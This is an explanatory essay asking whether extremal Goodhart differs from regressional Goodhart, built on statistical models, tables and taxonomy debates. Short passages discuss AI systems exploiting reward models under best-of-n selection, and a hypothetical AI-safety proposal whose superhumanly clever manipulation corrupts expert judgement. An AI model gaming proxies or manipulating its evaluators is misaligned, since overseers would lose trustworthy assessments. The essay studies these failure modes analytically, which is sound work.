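# Is extremal Goodhart a separate mechanism, or regressional Goodhart in the tail?

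## Two explanations of why high scores disappoint

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start choosing or steering by it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, schools use test scores to measure education, and universities use citation counts to measure the quality of research. In such cases, the option with the best score is often worse than its score suggests.

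Goodhart's law does not specify why high scores disappoint. One explanation, regressional Goodhart, is that high scores are partly luck, so picking the highest score means picking some good luck along with some real quality. Another, extremal Goodhart, is that the link between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme scores. Both concern the options with the highest scores, and people who use the terms disagree about whether extremal Goodhart is a separate mechanism or just regressional Goodhart in the tail, where values are rarest and most extreme.

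### Height as a proxy for basketball ability

Suppose a coach wants players with ability but knows only each candidate's height. Ability is the goal, V, and a candidate's level of ability is their true value. Height is the proxy, U, which the coach measures in place of the goal. U is put on the same scale as V, so each candidate's U is the ability that their height suggests. The error, X = U − V, is positive for a tall candidate with poor coordination and negative for a short one with superb coordination.

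Selection means choosing options for their high proxy score without altering how the options come about. The coach selects by measuring the candidates and keeping the tallest, but not by handing out thick-soled shoes. A convenient form of selection is best-of-n, which draws n options and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means stronger selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies best-of-n to language models by drawing n answers to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest under a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The baseline for judging any such procedure is the average true value of options taken without selection, which for the coach is the average ability of candidates picked at random.

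Height is a fairly good but imperfect proxy for basketball ability. The average height in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 feet 7 inches (Lewis, 2014, *Why the tails come apart*). But *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), which introduced the terms regressional and extremal Goodhart, notes that the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

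### The independent normal model

The simplest model of this situation makes two assumptions. True value and error are independent, so the error has the same distribution whatever the true value is. Both also follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0, the true value with variance 1 and the error with variance s². The number s is then the typical size of the error relative to the typical spread in true value. The proxy is the sum, U = V + X, and the average true value among options that score exactly u is

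E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + s²).

To see why, we can find the most likely combination of value v and error x that adds up to u. The probability density of a pair (v, x) falls as v² + x²/s² grows. Among pairs with v + x = u, that quantity is smallest when x = s²v, which gives v = u/(1 + s²). The true values of the options scoring u form a bell curve, so this most likely value is also their average.

When s = 1, error varies as much as true value does. A score of 4 is then about 55 times as likely to come from a true value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a true value of 4 and no error, because two fairly unusual values together are much less rare than one extremely unusual value. An option scoring 4 is therefore worth 2 on average, and the rest of its score is error.

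The average true value still rises with the score, from 2.5 at a score of 5 to 3 at a score of 6. Larger errors flatten the slope (with s = 3, the average true value at a score of 4 is only 0.4), but it stays positive for every value of s. A coach who has only the scores does best to pick the top scorer, and is wrong only to expect a true value as high as the score.

Gao and colleagues derive a version of the formula for any means and variances, and show that it also holds approximately for an error of any shape that stays within a narrow range. They reach the same conclusion, that the goal would always increase with the proxy if this were the only effect.

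For best-of-n with s = 1, the model gives these averages:

| Options drawn (n) | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best option in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

In every row, the pick is worth half its score and less than the best option available. Both gaps widen as n grows, but the pick from a thousand options is still worth about twice as much as the pick from ten.

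This happens even when the score is an unbiased estimate of the true value. In the model with s = 1, candidates whose true value is 2 score 2 on average, but candidates who score 2 are worth only 1 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, made this point about business decisions: someone who ranks projects by estimated value and takes the top one should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours projects that happen to be overestimated.

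### How the question arose

Lewis's essay had already compared two explanations of this kind. Extreme outliers on a predictor are seldom equally extreme on the outcome it predicts. For example, the players with the fastest serves are not the best tennis players, and the tallest people are not the best at basketball. One explanation is "too much of a good thing". Being very tall might reduce a player's agility so much that ability starts to fall with height, and a correlation computed over the whole population could hide that reversal. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common, but the divergence appears almost everywhere, and it would be odd if a separate trade-off explained every case.

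Lewis also gives a more general explanation that doesn't depend on a trade-off. Basketball ability depends on more than height, and far more people are very tall than extraordinarily tall. On a normal distribution, roughly forty times as many people are more than three standard deviations above the mean as are more than four above it. The larger group is much more likely to include someone who is also exceptionally strong and coordinated, so the best player probably comes from that group, even though the taller group is better on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between predictor and outcome, people four standard deviations above the mean on the predictor will on average be two above it on the outcome. (Lewis gives these figures for an R-squared of 0.5, but they follow from a correlation of 0.5, which is a weaker relation.) Lewis's phrase for this, "the tails come apart", has become another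 name for the regressional effect, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists it as one.

Garrabrant's essay, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 30 December 2017, describes both mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy selects for the true goal and also for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The essay models this as U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is noise. In extremal Goodhart, worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary worlds where someone observed the correlation between proxy and goal. Because these extreme worlds are rare in ordinary experience, they can combine a very high proxy with a low true value and barely affect the correlation. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant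 later split extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency, where a simplified relation fails outside the range in which it was roughly right, and change in regime, where the relation itself is different beyond some point. The taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, in which intervening on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends.

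A reader commenting under the essay asked whether extremal Goodhart was "just" a special case of regressional Goodhart. Lewis's picture of diverging tails, an elliptical scatter of points, was almost exactly what this reader had imagined for extremal Goodhart. Garrabrant answered that it was not a special case, placed Lewis's effect under regressional, and cited an example in which a limit on the possible options makes hard selection lower the true value. But Garrabrant added that the two can't be completely separated, because the regressional effect is always there.

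That concession means that a shortfall is no evidence of extremal Goodhart, because an option from the far end of the proxy's range will fall short of its score for regressional reasons whether or not anything else has gone wrong. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* returns to the question by applying the taxonomy to one case, judging how well people reason by how often they agree with you. It places regressional failures within the normal range of experience and extremal ones outside it, yet calls the two "the same type of error" with a very large difference in quantity. On this account, the line between them reflects what is normal for human beings and has no basis in the mathematics.

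### Mechanism, outcome and remedy

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the mechanisms differ, whether the outcomes differ, and whether the remedies differ. A mechanism is what causes the gap between score and true value. An outcome is what happens to the true value as selection grows stronger. The true value may keep rising, level off, fall back to the baseline or drop below it.

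*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by outcome alone. It keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then examines what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum. In the "benign" case, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options falls to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum. The independent normal model is benign. Far out in the tail, the remaining options have nearly identical scores, so differences in score explain little of the difference in true value, but the average true value keeps rising.

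An outcome does not identify its mechanism. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, defines "proxy failure" as a case in which maximising the proxy eventually makes true utility go down, and studies it in a model with no uncertainty, and so no luck, in it. In one example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only happiness. Someone who starts with 3 units of each and maximises happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, a drop from 6 to 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 units of each ends at the same place and has gained slightly. The mechanism is identical in both cases. (The process here changes the state of the world instead of choosing among given options, so it is not selection in the coach's sense.)

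*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) argues that the regressional effect should not be called Goodhart at all. If a seven-footer is still better at basketball on average than someone who is 6 feet 3 inches, the argument goes, then height is as good a measure at the top as it is lower down. Under the normal model this is right about the slope, since each extra point of score goes with the same average increase in true value at every level.

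When the effect is purely regressional, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest score, and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the typical value, and moves less reliable estimates further. The correction doesn't change the ranking if all the scores are equally reliable, but it can if they aren't. For example, a score of 4 with s = 1 is corrected to 2, while a score of 3 with s = 0.5 is corrected to 2.4.

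For extremal Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option whose score is high, but not so high that the option is unlike familiar ones. One way to do this is quantilization, picking at random from the highest-scoring fraction of a set of options that one trusts on the whole. If the average error across the trusted set is at most c, the expected overestimate when picking from the top fraction f is at most c/f, whatever the source of the error.

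The two explanations give conflicting advice, and following the wrong advice loses a lot of value. In the normal model with s = 1, a random pick from the top tenth of scores has an average true value of 1.24, compared with 2.29 for the top scorer out of a thousand. Where very high scores go with low true value, taking the top scorer could lose far more than that difference.

Different remedies do not prove that the mechanisms are different. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation, estimating within the range of one's data, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, estimating beyond it. They note that a Bayesian correction would in principle deal with both if one could trust one's prior probabilities about the extremes, but they think that trust is much harder to justify in the extremal case.

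Once these questions are separated, the disagreement about mechanism is about three points. One is what independent error can do alone. In the normal model, it can only shrink the gains from selection. Whether independent error with some other distribution could eliminate those gains, or push the true value below the baseline, is a mathematical question.

People also disagree about whether error that depends on the goal counts as noise. The difference U − V exists for any proxy and goal, so if every such difference counts as noise, every failure of selection is regressional by definition, including Wadlow's. If only independent error counts, much of what goes wrong in practice is not regressional.

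The remaining question is whether a different cause at the extremes counts as a new mechanism. Wadlow was so tall because of a pituitary disorder, unlike most tall players. One can treat the disorder as one more contribution to the error, or as a sign that height at that extreme no longer predicts playing ability the way it does among ordinary candidates.

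## The view that failure at extremes is a separate mechanism

In *New paper* (2018), MIRI's announcement of his paper with Manheim, Garrabrant repeated that proxies fail through at least four different mechanisms. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) People who take this view accept that luck inflates almost every high score, but they hold that something else can also go wrong at the extremes, even if luck plays no part.

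### How rare cases escape notice

The argument in *Goodhart Taxonomy* starts with how people come to trust a proxy. They notice that U and V tend to rise together, but nearly all the cases they have seen are ordinary ones. A coach, for example, learns that height helps by watching people of common heights.

Cases with a very high proxy are too rare to affect the correlation much, even if they go badly. Suppose that one option in 10,000 has a score of 6 and a true value of −6. The rest follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve, in which U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The bad options lower the overall correlation only from 0.80 to 0.79. A random sample of 1,000 options would have a 90% chance of including none of them.

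Selection then picks these cases because they have the highest scores. In this example, the average true value of the pick is 1.93 for the best of 100 options and 1.78 for the best of 1,000. For the best of 10,000 it is −2.66, far below the baseline of about 0. The correlation was accurate for the population as a whole, but it did not reveal how poor the options chosen by strong selection would be.

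So far, the argument shows only that extreme cases could be bad. Garrabrant expects trouble there because "patterns tend to break at simple joints". The exceptions to a pattern often share a simple description, and "U is very large" is a very simple one. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it relies on a rule of thumb that doesn't specify how often patterns break at high scores or how high the scores have to be.

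Garrabrant's main real-world example is the human taste for sugar. Sugar was scarce in our ancestors' environment, and eating more of it went with better nutrition and survival. People now seek out far more sugar than their ancestors had, and their health suffers. A commenter under the essay objected that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is not Goodhart's law. Garrabrant agreed that many mismatches between old data and a new environment have nothing to do with Goodhart. The label applies when optimising for a proxy makes it large and the environment differs as a result, so that the optimisation causes the failure.

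By this standard, a coach who moves to a league with lower baskets and finds that height matters less has not run into extremal Goodhart. A coach who searches the world for the tallest person and ends up with Wadlow has. (Sugar is a less clean example of selection, since food makers changed which foods exist as well as people choosing among them.)

### The joint normal test

*Goodhart Taxonomy* separates the two effects with a simple case. In a joint normal distribution, the extremal effect disappears and the regressional effect remains.

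As in the independent normal model, the average true value rises in a straight line with the score. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on how the shape of the error affects selection, points out that this holds for any joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. With means of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the line is V = 0.8U, where V is the average true value and U is the score. The same line applies at every score, so the relationship someone learns from ordinary options also holds for extreme ones.

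Extremal Goodhart never appears in the tail of a joint normal distribution, no matter how far out. This refutes one version of the rival view, which holds that extremal Goodhart is what regressional Goodhart becomes far enough into the tail.

However, the test shows only that the regressional effect can occur without the extremal one. Someone could still argue that extremal failures are regressional failures with an unusual kind of error, just as squares are rectangles even though some rectangles aren't squares. The normal distribution is also a favourable case, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that independent error with heavy enough tails can eliminate the gains from selection.

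Still, it is hard to get real harm out of plain noise. *Constructing Goodhart* describes the search for a model in which optimising for almost the right thing gives worse results than not optimising at all, and reports that one is surprisingly hard to build, given how common such failures seem to be. If the proxy is the true objective plus random noise, more optimisation still helps on average in a wide variety of cases. People who think extremal Goodhart is separate can take this as a sign that the bad cases involve something besides noise.

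### A limit on the possible options

Garrabrant's mathematical example of extremal Goodhart starts from the same joint normal distribution but keeps only the points within a fixed distance of the origin, which makes some combinations of U and V impossible. Such a boundary could arise when U and V draw on the same limited budget, so that spending all of it on the score leaves nothing for the true value.

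If the score U and the true value V have a correlation of 0.8, and only points within distance 5 of the origin are allowed (U² + V² < 25), the average true value at moderate scores follows the line V = 0.8U, as before. The line meets the boundary near U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that point, even the highest possible true value is below the line, and it shrinks as the score grows. (The essay gives the boundary as U² + V² < n and the endpoint as U = n, but the endpoint should be the square root of n.)

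| Proxy score (U) | Average V with no boundary | Highest possible V inside the boundary | Average V inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| 3.65 | 2.92 | 3.42 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.59 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| 4.9 | 3.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 5 (the limit) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

The average peaks a little before the line reaches the boundary, because the boundary already cuts off the luckiest options at those scores. After the peak, a higher score means a lower true value on average, a reversal that the joint normal distribution can't produce.

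The example also shows that a boundary can be hard to detect. It removes only about one point in 5,000 from the full distribution, and the correlation is still 0.80 to two decimal places. About one option in 14,000 scores above 3.65, so the true value starts to fall only when the best is chosen from roughly 10,000 options or more. Getting close to the endpoint takes far more options, since fewer than one in 100 million scores above 4.5. Someone who tested the proxy by taking the best of 10, then 100, then 1,000 options would see the true value improve each time.

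Someone who knew about the boundary could avoid the reversal by choosing an option that scored about 3.65 instead of a higher one, but the regressional shortfall would remain.

Garrabrant wrote in the comments that strong optimisation in this example is "actively working against you". That is accurate for each step past the peak, but the true value at the endpoint is 0, the same as the average with no selection. Extreme selection therefore loses all the gain from moderate selection but does no worse than a random pick would on average. This depends on where the boundary is. If it were a circle of the same size centred on U = 0 and V = −1, the highest-scoring possible option would have a true value of −1, which is below the baseline.

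### Model insufficiency and change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant give each of their two subtypes of extremal Goodhart a formula. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, which correspond to V and U here. For regressional Goodhart, they add normally distributed noise to the goal, as in the independent normal model. For model insufficiency, the formula is

M = G(s) + G′(s),

where s is the state of the system. The paper doesn't define G′, but the context suggests that it stands for whatever the simplified relation gets wrong. Unlike the noise in the regressional formula, it depends on the state. Two options in the same state have the same error, and neither of them is lucky.

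The paper's example is a curve fitted with too few terms. An analyst assumes that a relationship is a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small wherever there is data. Selection then moves to regions where those terms are large. For example, suppose an option's true value is t − 0.02t³, where t is a trait the analyst can measure. For t between −1 and 1, the cubic term changes the value by at most 0.02, so the analyst reasonably uses t as the score. But the true value is 2.72 at t = 4, 0.14 at t = 7, and −2.24 at t = 8, where the score has the wrong sign.

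In this example the same formula holds everywhere. Manheim and Garrabrant say that model insufficiency can occur even when the relation is the same inside and outside the observed range, because a limited range makes the exact relation hard to detect. A mistaken belief about the extremes is therefore enough to cause extremal failure, even if the world behaves no differently there.

That broadens the idea considerably. In Garrabrant's essay, extreme worlds are very different from ordinary ones, whereas the cubic curve is merely unfamiliar far out. Information can therefore also prevent this kind of failure, since a few observations near t = 7 would show the analyst the bend in the curve. With independent noise, observing more options helps the analyst predict the size of the shortfall but doesn't reveal which high scorers were lucky.

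For change in regime, the formula has two parts:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Here someone can learn the correct relation below a, without simplifying it, and still be wrong above it. In one of the paper's examples, an instrument that measures wind speed may give systematically low readings above the speed it is designed for, so the relation between measured wind and wind damage changes there. The paper also allows for cases where the instrument is accurate but the underlying process changes. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

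The instrument example fits the definition, but the error is in an unusual direction. If the readings are too low for the strongest storms, anyone selecting for damage would get more of it than expected. High scores lead to worse results than expected only when the change in regime makes the proxy read too high.

Even then, the formula describes a fairly mild failure if x and y are fixed numbers. With a = 5, x = 0 and y = −3, an option scoring 5 is worth 5 and an option scoring 5.1 is worth 2.1. But an option scoring 8 is worth 5 again, and one scoring 9 is worth 6. The true value drops once and then rises again, so choosing an option that scores above 8 is still better than stopping at 5. A lasting reversal requires a relation that slopes downward above a, or a boundary like the one in the truncated example.

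The two accounts of extremal Goodhart also give different but compatible examples of how it arises in machine learning. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents in its data too closely. Manheim and Garrabrant point to underfitting, in which a model is too simple to capture the real pattern. Either can give good predictions in the ordinary range and bad ones beyond it.

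A harder problem is that the paper's classification depends partly on what the selector assumed. Suppose the selector has ignored a cause that affects the metric. If this cause varies in the way the selector already expected errors to vary, Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as a worse case of regressional Goodhart. If it has some other distribution, they class the result as model insufficiency, and if it has a nonlinear effect, as a change in regime. An independent error with unexpectedly heavy tails would count as extremal by this rule, yet *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats the same kind of error as regressional. People who agree that there are two mechanisms can therefore still disagree about which one explains a given failure.

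### Smiling faces that are not people

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* made a different case for separating the two. The essay models the proxy as the true value plus an independent error, and the reviewer found that independence implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. It approximates the goal well in the ordinary domain where someone chose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or even fall as the goal rises.

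The reviewer uses smiling as an example. A smile on a human-looking face is ordinarily a sign of a happy human, but this connection disappears in a world that contains many more lifeless copies of humans than actual humans.

An example shows how this differs from noise. Someone looking for the happiest room counts the smiling faces in each. The count is imperfect because some people smile out of politeness and some happy people don't smile. If these errors are about as common in happy rooms as in unhappy ones, they behave roughly like independent noise, and a room with more smiles is still likely to be happier. But suppose a few of the rooms are filled with smiling dolls instead of people. Dolls take up less space than people and never stop smiling, so these rooms have the highest counts, even though nobody in them is happy. The dolls cause this error, and it is largest in the rooms that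 strong selection would choose.

Another commenter objected to writing the proxy as V + X. The notation suggests that the proxy contains some of the true value everywhere, plus an error. But the true value may drop out of a badly specified proxy entirely, as it does in the rooms of dolls.

The reviewer gave a second example, closer to the essay's subject. An expert who reads a proposal for making AI safe can usually judge its quality well. If the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion no longer has much to do with its quality. Here, too, something produces a high rating that was absent from the cases in which the expert earned people's trust.

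Both examples are strong evidence against modelling every failure as independent noise, but weaker evidence for two mechanisms, because someone who counts any difference between proxy and goal as noise can describe the dolls as a very large error. The essay acknowledges that independence fails in real life, and one of its authors, replying to a different critic, called extremal Goodhart more important overall. The essay assumed independence because its subject was regressional Goodhart, and the author wrote that under this assumption selection cannot make the expected true value worse than the baseline.

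## The view that it is ordinary regression where data are sparse

Many extremal failures look like regressional failures taken further. Ben Pace argued this in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a comment under Pace's own 2018 post on agreement as a sign of good reasoning, *Goodhart Taxonomy: Agreement*. The people who agree with you most may share your background, as two economists with the same training do, which is a regressional failure. The extreme version is an identical copy of you, which the post lists as an extremal failure. Similarly, people tend to agree with a boss, and the extreme version of a boss is the dictator of a small country. Pace concludes that only a "whopping quantitative distinction" separates the two types.

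Pace still keeps both terms because they lead to different advice. A warning about people with similar training is useful to someone deciding whose judgement to trust, but a warning against accidentally becoming a dictator doesn't help anyone.

The comment says that all the examples map across easily, but it gives only these two pairs. They work because each involves a trait that varies continuously from ordinary to extreme. The post also lists a mirror among its extremal failures, and a mirror isn't an extreme case of any trait that makes some people more agreeable than others. The post describes extremal cases as coming from "an entirely different process", which fits the mirror better than the dictator.

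A reader replied that a proxy can't have both a regressional and an extremal problem. The reader defined a regressional problem as one where the proxy stops working as soon as you optimise for it. For example, an empty inbox usually means that you have dealt with your email, but a filter that deletes every message also empties the inbox. With an extremal problem, optimising for the proxy works well until the proxy reaches very high values. More exercise, for example, improves your health until you need stimulants to replace the sleep you have given up for it.

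The logic is sound, but the first definition doesn't describe regressional Goodhart. In the independent normal model, stronger selection keeps raising the true value, but by less than it raises the score. (The inbox filter is closer to causal Goodhart, because it changes the proxy directly.) Under Garrabrant's definitions, regressional and extremal Goodhart can both affect the same proxy. In the example with a circular boundary, options fall short of their scores from the start, and the average true value starts to fall later.

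### What sparse data adds

Regression to the mean does not depend on how much data anyone has, so the phrase "regression where data are sparse" needs a more exact meaning. In the independent normal model, error makes up the same average share of the score at every level, so the effect is not special to the tail.

Sparse data matters when someone must learn the relation between proxy and goal from examples. Suppose farmers test a fertiliser on 100 plots of land. The doses average 100 kg per hectare, with a standard deviation of 5 kg. Let x be the number of standard deviations a dose is above the average, so that 150 kg is x = 10. The goal, V, is the yield compared with a normal harvest, scaled so that random variation between plots has a standard deviation of 1. An analyst fits a straight line to the results and uses the line's prediction for each dose as that dose's score, U.

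The fitted line will differ from the true one, because the 100 plots are only a sample. If the true relation is straight, the variance of the fitted value at dose x is

σ²(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

where σ is the standard deviation of the plots around the line, n is the number of plots, x̄ is their average dose and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The first term reflects uncertainty about the line's height in the middle of the data. The second reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the line extends.

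Here σ = 1, n = 100, x̄ = 0 and Sxx is about 100. The standard error, or typical size of the error in the fitted value, is 0.1 at the average dose, 0.5 at x = 5 and 1.0 at x = 10. The analyst would need 10,000 plots in the same range of doses to predict the yield at x = 10 as precisely as 100 plots allow at the average dose.

### How selection picks up estimation error

A large standard error causes disappointment only when the errors influence the choice. At x = 10 the fitted line is as likely to be too low as too high, so an analyst who had already settled on that fertiliser and that dose would be right on average.

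Suppose the farmers test three fertilisers on 100 plots each, and all three are equally good at every dose. The analyst recommends the one with the highest prediction. On average, the winner's prediction is too high by 0.08 at the average dose and by 0.85 at x = 10. This is the optimizer's curse, with the error growing toward the tail. Smith and Winkler illustrate the curse with three projects that are all worth 0 and have unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

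The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision maker picks the best project 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is only 0.07.

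These figures provide the best example for the sparse-data view. Suppose the second fertiliser yields 1 more than the first at every dose, and the third yields 1 more than the second. At the average dose, these differences are ten times the standard error, so the analyst almost always picks the best fertiliser and predicts its yield accurately. At x = 10, the analyst picks the wrong one about a quarter of the time and overestimates the yield by about 0.54. All three relations are straight lines at every dose, and only the accuracy of the analyst's estimates has changed, but someone looking only at the results might say that the relation between prediction and yield had broken down at high doses.

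The same arithmetic applies when a system repeatedly selects changes to itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a process that proposes several changes, measures each one and picks the best. The measured gain of the best change overstates its true gain by

(1 − h²)σκ + E[c].

In this formula, σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per candidate. The last term is the average of any error common to all the candidates, which is zero when the measurements use fresh data. The paper identifies the first term with regression to the mean. With three equally good candidates, h² is 0 and κ is 0.85, which reproduces Smith and Winkler's result.

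The sparse-data view can also account for cases that its opponents count as extremal. One is overfitting, the machine-learning example in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, since more training data makes a model less prone to it. According to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), when people train a model to approximate their objective and then optimise against it, the optimisation exploits the model's prediction errors, even if the model was highly accurate on its training data. The paper calls this an instance of regression to the mean.

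Data can also be sparse away from the ends of a scale. A model that predicts from many traits has few examples of most combinations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a million combinations, so a dataset of several thousand people leaves nearly all the combinations unobserved. An option can therefore have ordinary values on every trait and still have a combination of traits for which the prediction is mostly guesswork.

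Fresh data removes this kind of disappointment. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and estimating the true value with a second whose error is independent of the first's. After picking a fertiliser, the analyst could fit a new line to 100 new plots. The new prediction at x = 10 would still have a standard error of 1, but it would no longer be too high on average, because its error didn't influence the choice. The sparse-data view therefore accounts fully for sampling error, but it has more trouble when the analyst has assumed the wrong shape for the relationship.

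### A curve that looks straight

Suppose that too much fertiliser harms the crop, and the true relation is

V = x − 0.05x² + noise,

where the noise again has a standard deviation of 1. The average yield rises to 5 at x = 10 and returns to 0 at x = 20, where doubling the usual dose has gained the farmer nothing. Nearly all the tested doses are between x = −2 and x = 2. In that range the curved term changes the yield by at most 0.2, which is small beside the variation between plots.

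The analyst could fit a straight line or add a term for curvature. If the tested doses follow a normal distribution, the two methods give these results:

| Dose (x) | True average yield | Average prediction of the line | Line's standard error, 100 plots | Line's standard error, 10,000 plots | Curve's standard error, 100 plots | Curve's standard error, 10,000 plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
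| 5 | 3.75 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.95 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.95 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 28 | 2.8 |

The fitted curve is right on average at every dose, so its only problem is imprecision. With 100 plots, the estimate of the curvature has a standard error of about 0.07, larger than the true value of 0.05. The analyst can't tell the curve from a straight line and can reasonably leave the curvature term out. With 10,000 plots, the standard error is about 0.007, and the curvature is easy to detect.

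With 100 plots, the sparse-data view explains the failure well. The line predicts a yield of about 20 at x = 20, where the true yield is 0. An analyst who allowed for curvature would have a standard error of 28 at that dose, so an error of 20 would be unremarkable. The error looks like a sign that something new happens at high doses because it is ten times the standard error of the straight-line fit. On this view, the analyst had too little data to say anything about the yield at x = 20, and fitting a straight line hid this.

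With 10,000 plots, an analyst who still fits a straight line again predicts about 20. The standard error falls to 0.2, so the mistake is now a hundred times the standard error. The extra data makes the analyst more confident but no more accurate. Fitting a new line to 10,000 new plots wouldn't help either, because it would give nearly the same prediction.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a starker example. A treatment can take any value from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just below 1, then falls to 0 when the treatment is 1. The analyst has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over the whole range, and fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99 and has a height of 1, an analyst relying on the fitted line would choose a treatment of 1 and expect an outcome of 0.995,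 but the true outcome is 0. Yet the line's mean squared error over the whole range is only about 0.003, so it would do extremely well on an ordinary test of accuracy.

This is a counterexample to the sparse-data view in its simple form. The analyst has unlimited observations even in the region where the line fails, and doesn't extrapolate. The failure comes from using a straight-line model. As Bastani and colleagues explain, earlier work on the winner's curse assumed that random noise causes the errors, in which case evaluating the choice on separate data removes the bias. When the model has the wrong shape, the bias remains. They call both problems the winner's curse, but the shared name doesn't show whether the two have the same cause.

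They also find a problem closer to the sparse-data view. Flexible models can fit almost any shape, but people restrain them to prevent overfitting, in ways that pull predictions toward zero where data are thin. Optimisation can exploit this bias too. The bias arises because data are limited, but separate evaluation data don't remove it, because a second model fitted to those data and restrained in the same way tends to make similar mistakes.

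To see how large such errors can get in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated the problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which uses a fitted model to estimate the benefit of its own recommendations, nevertheless reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies using similar methods had reported gains of 22% to 75%. (That doesn't prove the published gains were false, and one of the research groups has since estimated its gains without relying on a fitted model.)

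Manheim and Garrabrant say that someone might use an oversimplified relation because they have too few observations to find the true one, or because they prefer a simpler measure. The sparse-data view accounts for the first reason, since more data would correct the mistake, but not the second, since a person who prefers the straight line will keep it however many plots they test.

### Curvature as one more source of error

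A defender of the sparse-data view can reply that nobody should be certain the line is straight. A Bayesian analyst would write the relation as V = x + cx² + noise and treat the curvature c as unknown. Suppose the analyst's prior for c is symmetric around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The term cx² then acts as another error, whose standard deviation is 0.1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 10 and 40 at x = 20. On this view, model insufficiency, as Manheim and Garrabrant call it, is noise that grows with distance from the data.

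This works quite well in the fertiliser example. With 100 plots, the Bayesian's average prediction at x = 20 is about 7, with a standard deviation of 23. An average of 7 is still too high, but far better than confidently predicting 20. With 10,000 plots, the average prediction is close to 0.

Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) points out that Bayesian methods often can't guarantee good results unless the true relation is one of the possibilities the analyst considered. In this essay, Demski withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. People instead need calibration, meaning that their estimates are not systematically too high or too low. Someone who has seen many estimates turn out too high can learn to lower the next one. But extreme values come up too rarely for people to learn this way, so Demski thinks calibration largely deals with regressional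 Goodhart but not with extremal Goodhart.

The Bayesian reply would also erase the distinction between regressional and adversarial Goodhart. Demski notes that if one's probabilities were objectively correct, choosing the option with the highest expected value would eliminate every type of Goodhart, including the adversarial type. Few people would conclude from this that a deceptive job applicant is just a source of noise. An ideal reasoner's ability to handle extremal and regressional failures in one calculation is therefore weak evidence that they have the same mechanism.

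### A break beyond the data

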